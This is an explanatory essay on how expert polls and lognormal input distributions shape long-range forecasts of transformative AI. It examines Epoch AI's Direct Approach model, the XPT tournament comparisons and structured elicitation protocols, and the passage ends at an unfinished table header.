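# Expert polls and lognormal inputs in long-range AI forecasts

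## What expert estimates do in a forecasting model

Models that forecast the arrival of advanced AI combine a handful of inputs, such as the yearly growth in spending on computing or the amount of computing a sufficiently capable system would need. They usually forecast transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the economy and society would rival that of the industrial revolution. The model needs a value for every input. Forecasters can look some of them up, but no record exists for others, so the people who build the model ask a few experts, often their own colleagues, for a range they believe in. This kind of questioning, which tries to express a person's uncertainty as probabilities, is called elicitation.

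### Why split the forecast at all

Asking experts to estimate a model's inputs rather than name a year has some experimental support, at least for questions with known answers. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and asked them almanac questions. Some participants guessed the answer directly, while others estimated its parts, which the experimenters then multiplied together. Estimating the parts improved accuracy on five of the six questions about very large, unfamiliar numbers. For the yearly number of American car accidents, direct guesses were typically off by a factor of 93, and estimates built from parts by a factor of less than 2.

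On four questions about smaller numbers, splitting the question into parts mostly made estimates worse. For the number of Argentines who immigrate to the United States each year, the typical error rose from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47. Participants were as unsure of each part as of the whole, so multiplying the parts only combined their errors. Errors in the same direction compound, so two parts that are each 20% too high give a product that is 44% too high.

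The date of transformative AI is an unfamiliar quantity. It is less clear whether its parts are easier to judge, and the answer varies from part to part. For spending on training runs (the long computations that produce AI models), forecasters can start from past data. The *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a 2023 forecast by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, cites growth of between 25.9% and 151.3% a year from 2015 to 2022. That range is wide, and forecasters still have to decide which training runs to count and whether the trend will last. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, lists trends in computing and investment among the inputs that have real predictive value.

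Forecasters can't extend a past trend to estimate how capable an AI must be to transform the economy, because nobody has observed such a system. Even the unit of measurement is up for debate. Epoch AI answered its version of the question with an internal poll of people who belong to the organisation building the model or work closely with it. MacGregor and Armstrong's evidence suggests that this kind of input is a concern, since an expert may be no better at estimating the required capability than at estimating the date.

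### What an expert's answer contains

Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has run elicitations on climate and energy, explains expert elicitation using the example of a drive to the airport. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, he questions an imaginary colleague who has made the trip many times. The colleague first says the longest possible drive is 45 minutes. Then he remembers one that took 60 and raises his maximum to 65. After more questions, he gives a 98% chance that today's drive will take less than 60 minutes and a 65% chance that it will take more than 40.

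Those answers are points on a distribution, which describes the values a quantity might take and how likely each part of the range is. A percentile is the value with a given share of the probability below it. For this colleague, 60 minutes is the 98th percentile and 40 minutes is the 35th, because a 65% chance of a longer drive leaves 35% for a shorter one. The median is the 50th percentile, so he thinks the drive is equally likely to be longer or shorter than that. A smooth curve through his two answers puts the median at about 43 minutes. An 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, here from about 34 to 53 minutes, with a 10% chance on either side. Forecasters often call this a confidence interval. The mean is the average of all possible values, weighted by probability, and a small chance of a very long drive can raise it well above the median.

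Two shapes of curve do most of the work in AI forecasts. A normal distribution is the familiar symmetrical bell: a drive 10 minutes longer than the median is as likely as one 10 minutes shorter. A lognormal distribution has the same symmetry for multiplication, so that a drive of twice the median is as likely as one of half the median. It never falls below zero, and it has a long tail on the high side. (The name comes from the fact that the logarithm of such a quantity follows a normal distribution.)

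The choice between a normal and a lognormal curve hardly matters for the colleague's well-known route, since both give nearly the same interval. It matters more as the range widens, and experts on AI often give ranges that span a factor of a hundred or more. If a visitor to a strange city gives an 80% interval of 20 to 80 minutes for a drive across it, a lognormal curve fitted to that interval has a median of 40 minutes and a mean of about 46. A normal curve has a median and mean of 50 minutes, and it implies a nearly 2% chance that the drive takes less than zero minutes.

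The airport example also differs from the AI case because drive times vary from day to day and a colleague could record them, whereas the amount of computing needed for transformative AI with today's methods is a single unknown number. A distribution for that number describes the expert's state of knowledge. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) calls this the Bayesian view of probability, in which a probability is a person's degree of belief given what that person knows.

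### A toy model with two inputs

Suppose that transformative AI needs some multiple of the computing used in today's largest training run, and that the computing available to developers grows by a steady percentage each year. An expert estimates the requirement as a lognormal distribution with a median of 1,000 times today's amount and an 80% interval from 100 to 10,000 times. The growth rate comes from past data and has a normal distribution centred on 100% a year (a doubling), with an 80% interval from 50% to 150%. If both inputs take their median values, transformative AI is about ten years away, because ten doublings multiply the supply by 1,024.

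That single answer throws both ranges away. A Monte Carlo simulation keeps them. A computer draws one requirement at random from the first distribution and one growth rate from the second, works out the year in which supply meets requirement, writes it down and starts again, thousands of times over. Baxter, Raich and Dillon-Merrill (2021), in *Addressing Uncertainty in Regulatory Impact Analysis*, describe the same routine for the costs of proposed US regulations, with inputs such as the number of affected firms and the wages of inspectors. Four runs of the toy model might look like this:

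| Requirement (times today's) | Growth per year | Years until arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 80% | 9.7 |
| 8,000 | 130% | 10.8 |
| 1,500 | 45% | 19.7 |
| 600 | 160% | 6.7 |

Over many thousands of runs, a tenth arrive within about 6 years, half within about 10 and nine tenths within about 18. The probability of arrival by a given year is the share of runs that have arrived by then, and Epoch AI reads its results the same way. About one run in two hundred draws a growth rate of zero or less and never arrives. Because of these runs, the mean arrival date is not finite, but the median is still usable.

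The forecast range extends further on the late side than on the early side because slow growth delays the date by more than fast growth brings it forward. If supply must grow 1,000-fold, the wait is 17 years at 50% growth a year and 7.5 years at 150%. The expert's estimate of the requirement is vague, but it adds less uncertainty to the date than the growth rate does. While supply doubles every year, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only 3.3 years. If supply grew by 20% a year, the same error would move it by more than 12 years. How much a judged input matters therefore depends on the other inputs, and can't be determined from the width of the expert's range.

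The toy model also relied on an unstated assumption that its two inputs, the requirement and the growth rate, were independent. Baxter and colleagues warn against drawing inputs independently when the quantities move together. They give the example of a simulation that draws height and weight separately and produces people who are six feet tall and weigh 100 pounds. In the toy model, developers who faced a larger requirement might well raise more money to meet it, in which case independent draws would pair high requirements with slow growth too often.

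### Three spreads that readers confuse

The first expert's interval, from 100 to 10,000, reflects one person's uncertainty. With one doubling a year, it corresponds to arrival between 6.6 and 13.3 years from now.

A second, equally confident expert might give a median of 100,000 times today's computing, with an interval from 10,000 to 1,000,000. Her median implies a wait of 16.6 years. Neither expert's interval reflects the disagreement between their medians, so a forecaster who polled only one of them would miss it. Sarma and colleagues observe that even people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive. A model builder can merge the two distributions into a wider one, but if the experts understand the problem differently, the merged curve may not represent what either of them thinks.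 Morgan generally prefers to display the answers side by side.

The spread of the model's output, 6 to 18 years in the toy model, combines the first expert's uncertainty about the requirement with the uncertainty about growth. It does not include uncertainty about whether the model has the right structure. If growth stalls for a reason that the model has no input for, the true date can fall far outside the range, and running the model more times would not reveal that risk.

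For that reason, the output need not match what anyone believes, including the model's authors. Epoch AI tells readers not to take its model's results as its authors' overall view. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gave a median of late 2030 when run on the inputs of Eli Lifland, one of its authors. He then moved his own median to mid-2032, chiefly to allow for undiscovered faults in the model and for data shortages that it leaves out.

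A much larger gap appeared when forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) were used as inputs to Epoch's model. The tournament gathered long-range forecasts from domain experts and from superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the superforecasters' inputs produced a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly in a later survey, the superforecasters put the chance at 3.75%. For the experts, the figures were 65% and 16%. The tournament supplied only some of the inputs, so part of the gap may come from the others. But a difference of that size also suggests that the forecasters would not have accepted the way the model derives a date from its inputs, whatever they thought of the individual inputs.

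### For and against judged inputs

The best argument for using expert estimates as inputs is that the alternative involves just as much guesswork. A modeller who doesn't poll anyone about the required capability must still enter a number, and a single number is a guess that omits the uncertainty. An expert who names a year directly has made the same guess without stating it. Other fields also rely on expert judgement. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* states that all but the most standardised assessments need it for at least some of their uncertainties.

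Publishing a guess lets other people examine and change it. AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its model's values rest on data, calls the rest "intuitive guesses", and invites readers who disagree to change them. The XPT comparison was possible only because Epoch AI had published its inputs. Modellers can also replace a stated guess when they have better evidence. Epoch AI at first polled its own researchers on the pace of algorithmic progress (how quickly better methods cut the computing needed for a given result), and in July 2023 it replaced the poll with an estimate from data on computer vision. A second polled input still adjusts that estimate for the difference between vision systems and transformative ones, but readers can now see which part rests on data and which on judgement.

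The finished forecast can look better supported than it is. Ten thousand runs of the toy model would estimate its median to within about a month, but that precision concerns only the random draws. The estimate would be just as precise if the expert had made up the requirement, and a reader who sees a smooth curve and a percentage for every year cannot tell whether that happened.

There may also be no experts whose forecasts are worth eliciting. Morgan cautions that people can know a great deal about a subject and still have little basis for predicting it, and that this doubt grows as questions move from well-tested science towards individual and social behaviour. The arrival of transformative AI depends partly on regularities in how AI systems improve with scale, which researchers have measured, and partly on what investors and governments decide to do. Experts on scaling may not be good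 at predicting those decisions. Morgan's *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) argues that elicitation is neither cheap nor easy when done properly, and that it makes sense only where the best available research will still leave too little knowledge for a timely decision. AI forecasting arguably meets that condition, but a quick poll of colleagues is not obviously elicitation done properly.

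William Sutherland and Mark Burgman, in the University of Cambridge's *Experts Only*, complain that policy makers use expert evidence "as though it were data", and ask them to test it as strictly as they would test data. The colleague's intervals for the airport drive are easy to test by recording them for a few weeks and counting how often the real time falls inside. Forecasters of advanced AI cannot yet do the same for their main question because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the field has no resolved forecasts against which to check anyone's probabilities.

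## Epoch's Direct Approach model, from internal poll to forecast date

Epoch AI published nearly all the inputs of its 2023 forecast, so a reader can follow every step from a staff poll to a date. The method, which Epoch calls the Direct Approach, dates from February of that year. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) asked how much computation it would take to train a language model whose writing a human expert could not tell from another expert's. Epoch built a forecast around their answer and published it in May as an interactive web page where readers could enter their own numbers.

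In the best-known earlier forecast of this kind, from 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation transformative AI would need by comparing it with biological quantities, such as the computation a brain performs over a human lifetime. Barnett and Besiroglu objected that Cotra's estimate spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that nobody could check the method against milestones short of human-level AI. They wanted to base their forecast on something researchers had measured.

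### From prediction error to convincing text

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, a token being a word or part of one. Its average error, called the loss, falls in a regular way as developers enlarge the model and train it on more text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind fitted a curve to that decline, now known as the Chinchilla scaling law after a model they trained:

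L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated from their training runs. E is the part of the loss that training cannot remove, because human writing is never fully predictable.

The Direct Approach depends on the remainder, L − E, which training can reduce. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, gives a compact formula for it, assuming that developers divide their computing in the best way between a larger model and more text:

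L − E = 1070 / C^0.154

C is the amount of computation used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps). At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Liu's figure for OpenAI's GPT-4, the reducible loss is about 0.136, and a hundred times more computation only halves it.

A hypothetical judge reads a text one token at a time to decide whether a human or the model wrote it. Each token shifts the odds, and the reducible loss is the average shift on a logarithmic scale. A perfect judge would know how likely each writer was to produce each token, and could stop when the odds reached 10 to 1. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so against GPT-4 this judge would need about 2.3 / 0.136, or 17 tokens.

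Real judges need more. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human shifts the odds in the same direction as the perfect judge but by only a fixed fraction of the amount. The slowdown factor, s, is the number of times more text the human therefore needs. K-performance is the average number of tokens a human expert must read before reliably telling the model's output from a human expert's. With Liu's 10-to-1 threshold (Barnett and Besiroglu use 90% confidence, or 9 to 1), the three quantities fit together like this:

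K = 2.3 × s × C^0.154 / 1070

For a slowdown factor of 10, Liu finds that GPT-4 could pass for human for about 170 tokens, or 150 words. A forecaster runs the formula the other way. She decides how long a text the model must sustain, estimates how slow human judges are, and solves for the computing:

C = (1070 × K / (2.3 × s))^6.5

The exponent of 6.5 (1 divided by 0.154) makes the answer extremely sensitive to the estimates of K and s. Doubling K multiplies the amount of computing by about 90, and a tenfold error in either K or s throws it off by a factor of about three million.

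To get from convincing text to transformative AI, Barnett and Besiroglu assume that "indistinguishability implies competence". In their chess example, if a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a program's play from another grandmaster's, and most games end well before that, the program must be about as good as a grandmaster. The reverse doesn't hold, since a program that plays far better than any human can be easy to spot. Developers might also find a way to automate research that takes less computing than perfectly imitating researchers. For both reasons, the method gives an upper bound on the computing needed. The bound is soft because the method also assumes that the scaling law holds far beyond the range in which anyone has tested it.

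The forecaster Nuño Sempere, who reviewed the work before the interactive page went up, liked the idea but doubted how it modeled the human judge. In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Sempere (2023) points out that people who knew they were slow to update could update faster. He suspects that human judges also misread some of the evidence, taking a sign of a machine for a sign of a person, and a constant slowdown can't represent that error. He also notes that a model might write almost perfectly but occasionally make an obvious mistake that identifies it as a machine, as some image generators did with human hands. An average shift per token describes such a model badly.

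Barnett was hardly more confident. In *A proposed method for forecasting TAI*, the blog post introducing the method, he called it very speculative and said it would most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting, though he thought the existing alternatives were probably worse.

### Two numbers from a staff poll

The scaling law does not provide K or s. For K-performance, Epoch AI uses a lognormal distribution with an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which it attributes to an internal poll. It chose scientific papers as the task because it expects AI that can do science to be transformative, and it anchored the estimate to the length of a typical manuscript, which it calculates as 5,600 tokens.

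The median of the distribution is about 21,000 tokens, nearly four times the anchor of one average paper, which falls at only about the 24th percentile. The combined answer therefore gives roughly three chances in four that a model must stay convincing for longer than one average paper. One decent reason for that view is that a research programme runs through many papers, but Epoch doesn't report the respondents' reasons.

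The slowdown factor comes from an internal poll too. Epoch gives it a lognormal distribution with a median of 53.1, a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th of 290, which corresponds to an 80% interval of about 6.6 to 430. Epoch describes it as perhaps the most subjective input of all, since it had no reliable data on how fast trained judges can spot a model's text. Putting these values into the formula shows how much depends on them:

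| K-performance (tokens) | Slowdown factor | Training computing needed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 21,000 | 53 | about 10³⁴ |
| 2,000 | 53 | about 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 222,000 | 53 | about 7 × 10⁴⁰ |
| 21,000 | 6.6 | about 10⁴⁰ |
| 21,000 | 430 | about 2 × 10²⁸ |

The simulation varies both inputs at once. If the scaling law is exactly right, they give an 80% interval for the computing of about 10²⁵ to 10⁴³ FLOP. That is 18 orders of magnitude, not much narrower than the range for which Barnett and Besiroglu criticised Cotra. They could answer that their uncertainty is easier to reduce, because an experiment can measure the slowdown factor. They designed one in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it, with rewards for speed and good calibration.

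Liu made a rough estimate of the slowdown factor from an existing game, *Human or Not?*, whose players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. Players guessed correctly 60% to 70% of the time after about 30 to 50 tokens. Liu compared that with what a perfect judge could have achieved against GPT-4 and got a factor between 5 and 14. The estimate is shaky, since the game used several bots and most of their makers have not published the training details it requires. Still, Liu's range lies between roughly the 7th and 21st percentiles of Epoch's distribution. Lowering the factor from 53 to 10 increases the required computing about 50,000 times, because a lower factor means a judge who is harder to fool. With a factor of 10 and a paper of 4,000 words, Liu calculated that the training run would cost 200 years of world economic output, and concluded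 that the first human-level AI won't be a scaled-up GPT.

Little is known about who answered Epoch's poll. Epoch's description of the interactive model doesn't give the number of respondents, the wording of the questions or the individual answers. Barnett and Besiroglu write in a footnote to their report that they elicited estimates from Epoch team members and averaged them with either an arithmetic or a geometric mean, "depending on whichever we thought was more appropriate". This was almost certainly the same poll. The report's 15th and 85th percentiles for K-performance are 3,129 and 141,714 tokens, and a lognormal curve through those points has an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000, exactly the later default. The slowdown figures also agree to within rounding.

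The choice of mean matters. Suppose three colleagues put K at 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 tokens. The arithmetic mean is 74,000 and the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) is 20,000. Raising K to the power of 6.5 turns that difference into a factor of nearly 5,000 in the amount of computing. Nobody outside Epoch can tell which mean produced the published median, or whether the interval is wide because colleagues disagreed or because each was very unsure.

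Epoch has been more open about another staff poll. For a review of published AI timelines, it asked staff how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, then printed the anonymous answers and averaged them. One respondent put half of the total weight on a model to which two colleagues gave 15% and 8%. A similar table would make the K-performance poll much easier to assess.

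### Repairing the distribution

With the scaling law fixed, the poll implies about a 10% probability that the requirement is below 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an amount of computing that GPT-4 had already used without transforming the economy. Barnett and Besiroglu noticed this problem. Simply cutting off everything below the largest training run would make the distribution start unnaturally abruptly, since a failure at 10²⁵ FLOP is also evidence against a requirement only slightly above it.

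Epoch says it had no principled solution and settled on a workable one. It treats transformative AI as a random event whose yearly chance rises with the size of the largest training run, and updates on the years in which the event did not happen. The interactive version of the model counts eight years without transformative AI at 10¹⁷ FLOP, two at 10²³ and one at 10²⁵.

In July 2023 Epoch made a further adjustment, because the method gives an upper bound and the forecast needs a central estimate. It shrank the distribution towards 10²⁵ FLOP by a factor of 5/7 on the logarithmic scale. This cuts a requirement of 10³² FLOP, seven orders of magnitude above that point, a hundredfold to 10³⁰, and one of 10³⁹ ten-thousandfold to 10³⁵. Epoch explains why it wanted lower values but gives no derivation for 5/7, so the factor is also a judged input, though it looks like a technical correction.

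### The other inputs

The rest of the model forecasts the supply of computing. Epoch multiplies the money spent on the largest training run by the computing each dollar buys, and then by a factor for better algorithms. The product is "effective" computing, measured in what the algorithms of 2023 would have needed. Its inputs have very different origins. (Where Epoch publishes only the parameters of a distribution, the interval in the table follows from them.)

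| Input | Default, with 80% interval where there is one | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling-law exponents | α = 0.34, β = 0.28, each with a standard deviation of 0.05 | DeepMind's training runs; no source for the standard deviations |
| K-performance | 2,000 to 222,000 tokens | Internal poll |
| Slowdown factor | 6.6 to 430 | Internal poll |
| Algorithmic progress in computer vision | 0.244 to 0.775 orders of magnitude a year | Historical data |
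| Speed of progress relative to vision | 0.36 to 1.24 times | Internal poll |
| Limit on algorithmic progress | 2.2 to 12 orders of magnitude | Internal poll |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2023 | $61 million | Tentative estimate for GPT-4, extended by trend |
| Growth in that cost | 146% to 246% a year, as printed | Historical data |
| Growth in world output | 0.4% to 4.75% a year | OECD projection, with a chosen range |
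| Largest share of world output spent on one run | 0.0137% to 1.46% | Judgement |
| Speed of the best chips | Published projection | Historical data |
| Gains from specialised chips | 0.04 to 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, at most 250-fold in total | Internal poll; judgement for the limit |

Five inputs come from internal polls, and several others combine data with a range chosen by judgment. The scaling-law exponents are based on data, but lowering both by one standard deviation from their central estimates increases the required computing more than a millionfold.

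According to Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting*, users of the interactive page changed most inputs by typing in a 10th and a 90th percentile. Epoch's simulation notes show how these two numbers became a distribution. For a lognormal input, the calculation starts with their natural logarithms. The largest share of world output, 0.0137% to 1.46%, gives −4.29 and 0.38. The midpoint of these logarithms is −1.96, and half the distance between them, divided by 1.28 (the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve to its 90th percentile), is 1.82. Epoch's notes list −1.96 and 1.82 as the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm. For a normal input, the same steps apply to the percentiles themselves.

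That routine can shift an estimate unintentionally. Epoch says it centred its range for world economic growth, 0.4% to 4.75% a year, on the 1.9% implied by an OECD projection. But the midpoint of that range is 2.6%, and the simulation notes use a normal distribution with a mean of 2.58%. The error hardly affects the forecast date. A normal curve fitted the same way to the interval for algorithmic progress, though, is centred on 0.51 orders of magnitude a year, while the historical study estimated 0.4. Algorithms would then improve 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

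The spending growth figure may contain a simpler mistake. Epoch gives the historical range as 25.9% to 151.3% a year and its default as an increase of 146% to 246%. If the default figures are growth factors, so that spending multiplies by 1.46 to 2.46 each year, the increase is 46% to 146%, which would fit the historical range much better. Epoch's notes can't be used to check this because they still list an older interval of 34% to 91%.

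### From requirement to date

Each run of the simulation starts with about $61 million of spending at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which buys 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. As in the toy model, the run continues until supply meets the requirement. Spending grows and algorithms improve at the rates drawn, and both level off as they approach their limits.

Here too, fast growth means that a large uncertainty about the requirement becomes a much smaller one about the date. A tenfold error in K-performance shifts the requirement by 6.5 orders of magnitude, or by about 4.6 after Epoch's shrinking. If effective computing grew tenfold a year, the smaller shift would move the date by less than five years. The date becomes more sensitive to the requirement as growth nears the model's limits. At median values, spending can rise about 2,700-fold, algorithms can improve about 160,000-fold and specialised chips can add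 250-fold, which together give 11 orders of magnitude on top of economic growth and ordinary progress in chips. Runs that draw a very large requirement use up most of these gains and then take decades more to reach it.

The forecast in the last published version has a long tail. The median date for transformative AI is 2029, but the 90th percentile is 2084. The model gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100.

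Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, tried other values for the two polled inputs on the interactive page. Changes that the group did not consider wildly implausible made the median decades later. Changes in the other direction had little effect, and the earliest median the group could produce was 2025. The model already assumes that transformative AI had not arrived, so the median could not move much earlier.

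The median also moved when Epoch revised its data-based inputs. In August 2023 the defaults still gave 2036. In October Epoch raised its estimates of spending growth and algorithmic progress, which probably accounts for most of the shift to 2029. The polled distributions for K-performance and the slowdown factor had not changed since February.

### Replacing defaults with tournament forecasts

In August 2023 Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, tested the model with other people's numbers. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaces three defaults with the tournament's median forecasts, which participants had made by October 2022:

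| | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress (orders of magnitude a year) | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Growth in that cost per year | 34% to 91.4% | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% |
| Median year of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
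| Chance by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Everything else stayed on Epoch's defaults, including K-performance, the slowdown factor and the limits on growth. The tournament had no questions on the inputs that determine the computing requirement, and its question on the price of computing did not match the corresponding input. Between 14 and 19 "experts" answered each question, of whom only 5 to 7 specialised in the relevant field.

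Growth in spending made the largest difference, followed closely by algorithmic progress. Spending rises about 130-fold in a decade at 63% a year, the middle of Epoch's range at the time, but little more than doubles at 8.7%, the middle of the superforecasters' range. The starting cost barely mattered. The superforecasters' figure of $35 million was probably too low when they gave it, since Epoch's later estimate implies that OpenAI had already spent more on GPT-4.

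Epoch's intervals in the table are 80% intervals, but the tournament asked for the 5th and 95th percentiles, which enclose 90%. According to a footnote, the two are "not directly comparable". Hadshar and the institute do not say whether they narrowed the tournament's intervals before entering them. If they didn't, they entered a 90% interval as an 80% one, and the model drew from a distribution about 28% too wide. The correct range for the superforecasters' spending growth would have been about 6.9% to 10.5% instead of 6.4% to 11%. That difference is small compared with the default range of 34% to 91.4%, and it can't explain a shift of three decades.

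The way they derived the growth rates is a bigger concern. Tournament participants forecast the cost of the largest AI experiment in 2024, 2030 and 2050, and the analysis uses the average growth rate implied between 2024 and 2050. Some participants expected costs to climb for a few years and then flatten, so their average already includes the plateau. Epoch's model takes the growth rate before any plateau, because it applies its own spending limit afterwards. Substituting the average therefore slows spending twice in those cases, and probably makes the resulting dates later than the forecasts justify.

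The post also doesn't make clear which baseline produced the median of 2036. One table lists Epoch's default for algorithmic progress as 0.21 to 0.65, and another lists it as 0.35 to 0.75, the polled interval that Epoch had dropped in July. Each figure is an average of five simulations, and the analysts discarded three of roughly 50 results, all beyond 2100, as a likely glitch. These problems make 2065 and 2052 rough figures, but they don't overturn the main result that slower growth pushes the date back by decades.

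### Why the direct answers were so much lower

The chances of transformative AI by 2070 that superforecasters and experts gave in the later survey (3.75% and 16%) fall far below the model's 53% and 65%. The people who answered that survey were only some of the participants, which might seem to explain the gap. It doesn't, because the model run on the survey respondents' own forecasts still gives about 54% and 64%. (The post mentions 35% and 46% at one point, which looks like a slip.)

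Part of the gap comes from the definition. Epoch's model counts transformative AI as arriving when someone could afford the training run. The survey defined it as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%, while the OECD projection behind Epoch's default implies growth of 1.9% a year. A forecaster could expect very capable AI by 2070 and still doubt that factories, regulators and customers would adapt fast enough for such a jump. The same survey also asked about artificial general intelligence, defined to include cheap AI that could do all human work, even without that growth. The superforecasters' answer then rose to 13% and the experts' to 25%. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in the tournament itself gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060. Much of the gap between the model and the forecasters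 may therefore come from the difference between having the technology and seeing its economic effects.

The definition can't be the whole explanation, since 13% and 25% are still far below the model's figures. Judging by comments during the tournament, Hadshar and the institute think the forecasters would be unlikely to accept the model's assumptions or its remaining inputs. Someone who doubts that a larger language model could ever do original science would reject the scaling argument at any value of K. Others might accept the argument but expect a model to need coherence over a whole research career, perhaps millions of tokens, and they would get a requirement too large for supply to meet for decades. Nobody asked the forecasters for their own K-performance or slowdown factor, so the number who held either view is unknown.

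The direct answers are also inconsistent. The superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of growth above 15% by 2070 when it was called transformative AI, but 3% for the same growth by 2100. The probability for 2100 cannot be lower, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The experts' answers were more inconsistent, at 16% and 10%. Small probabilities of distant events evidently shift with the wording, so I would not read 3.75% as a precise belief that the model failed to reproduce. But these inconsistencies of a few percentage points are much smaller than the gap of nearly 50.

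### What Epoch has used since

Epoch switched off the model's interactive controls in March 2024 and left the code available. The model's best-supported input was DeepMind's fit of the Chinchilla scaling law, which came from hundreds of training runs. In April, Epoch's researchers reported that they could not reproduce that fit and published corrected constants. Convergence Analysis put these into an earlier version of the Direct Approach code and got shorter timelines.

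The Direct Approach treats spending as a trend that continues until it reaches a limit. Epoch contrasted this with models that derive investment from their other variables, such as one Tom Davidson published in 2022. It also warned that simple extrapolation can overstate the chance of very long timelines. In 2025, Epoch released GATE, an economic model of AI automation in which investment responds to the expected returns from AI.

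Davidson's model treats investment in more detail, but the computing needed for training is still an input that someone has to estimate by judgment. One reader of Barnett's post entered 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ FLOP, the ends of Barnett's central range, into Davidson's model and got dates between 2029 and 2044.

Epoch also measures what AI systems can already do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an April 2026 report that found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, driven by models trained to reason step by step. Such measurements don't give a date for transformative AI, but they can be made without estimating K-performance.

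## Choosing the experts and putting the question

Epoch AI documented little of the procedure for its staff poll. Researchers in conservation, medicine and food safety also rely on expert estimates, and some have written detailed procedures for collecting them. These procedures differ on whether the experts should reach one shared answer, but they have most steps in common. The organizers define the quantity, choose people with different kinds of knowledge, train them, collect their answers in private, let them compare views, collect their answers again and record their reasons.

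### Defining the quantity

Experts who disagree about a quantity should at least agree on how to measure it. "How capable must an AI be to transform the economy?" fails that test because no observation would settle the disagreement. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) advises question writers to state the time, place, unit and method of measurement, and to have at least two specialists, preferably from outside the panel, check the draft.

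A loose definition can also mislead readers of the results. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had 272 experts rate 24 kinds of AI risk. According to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the experts judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if current trends continue. But the survey counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, and a single hurricane can cause $100 billion in damage. Readers who picture a million deaths will overestimate how alarmed the experts were.

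The phrase "best guess" also needs a definition, because experts who agreed completely could otherwise report different numbers. Hemming and colleagues leave open whether it means the mean, the median or the most likely value, since their standard procedure collects a best estimate with bounds rather than a full distribution. The three are equal for a symmetrical bell curve, but they differ widely for Epoch's distribution of K-performance (the length of text over which a model must pass for a human expert). Its most likely value is about 720 tokens, its median 21,000 and its mean about 114,000.

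### Choosing and preparing the experts

Age, publications and reputation help organisers find candidates, but Hemming and colleagues report that they are very poor guides to who will estimate well. Past performance on closely related questions is the best guide, and some methods use it to weight each expert's answers. Organisers rarely have such records in advance, so Hemming and colleagues accept anyone who can understand the questions, and they look for variety in training and experience. They aim for 10 to 20 people, although the studies they cite found only small gains beyond 6 to 12.

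The slowdown factor is how much more text a human judge needs than a perfect one. A varied panel for estimating it might include language-model researchers, journal editors and psychologists who study how people revise beliefs. A panel made up only of people who work on the forecast would lack some of that knowledge, and its members might have a stake in the result.

Knowing a subject doesn't teach anyone to express doubt as a probability. Hemming and colleagues suggest practice questions whose answers soon become known, such as questions about the weather or share prices. Tony O'Hagan, one of the two statisticians behind the Sheffield framework described below, has developed an online course for the same purpose, which he describes in *Consultancy in elicitation*.

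The experts then answer privately, so that nobody follows the most senior or most confident person. In an example from Hemming and colleagues, a panel estimated the density of starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the experts put it at 0.5 or less, and the remaining answer raised the average to 10.16. After a discussion, three people changed their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true value of 0.14.

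Taking the median would also have limited the effect of the stray answer, but it wouldn't have shown why the expert gave it. An extreme estimate may come from misreading a unit, which is a common mistake, or from knowing something the other experts don't.

### SHELF, IDEA and Delphi

Three procedures organise these steps differently. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, is a package of documents, templates and software from the University of Sheffield. IDEA, the procedure in Hemming and colleagues' guide, stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. In the older Delphi method, experts answer repeatedly and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) compares all three for use in health policy.

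| Step | SHELF | IDEA | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
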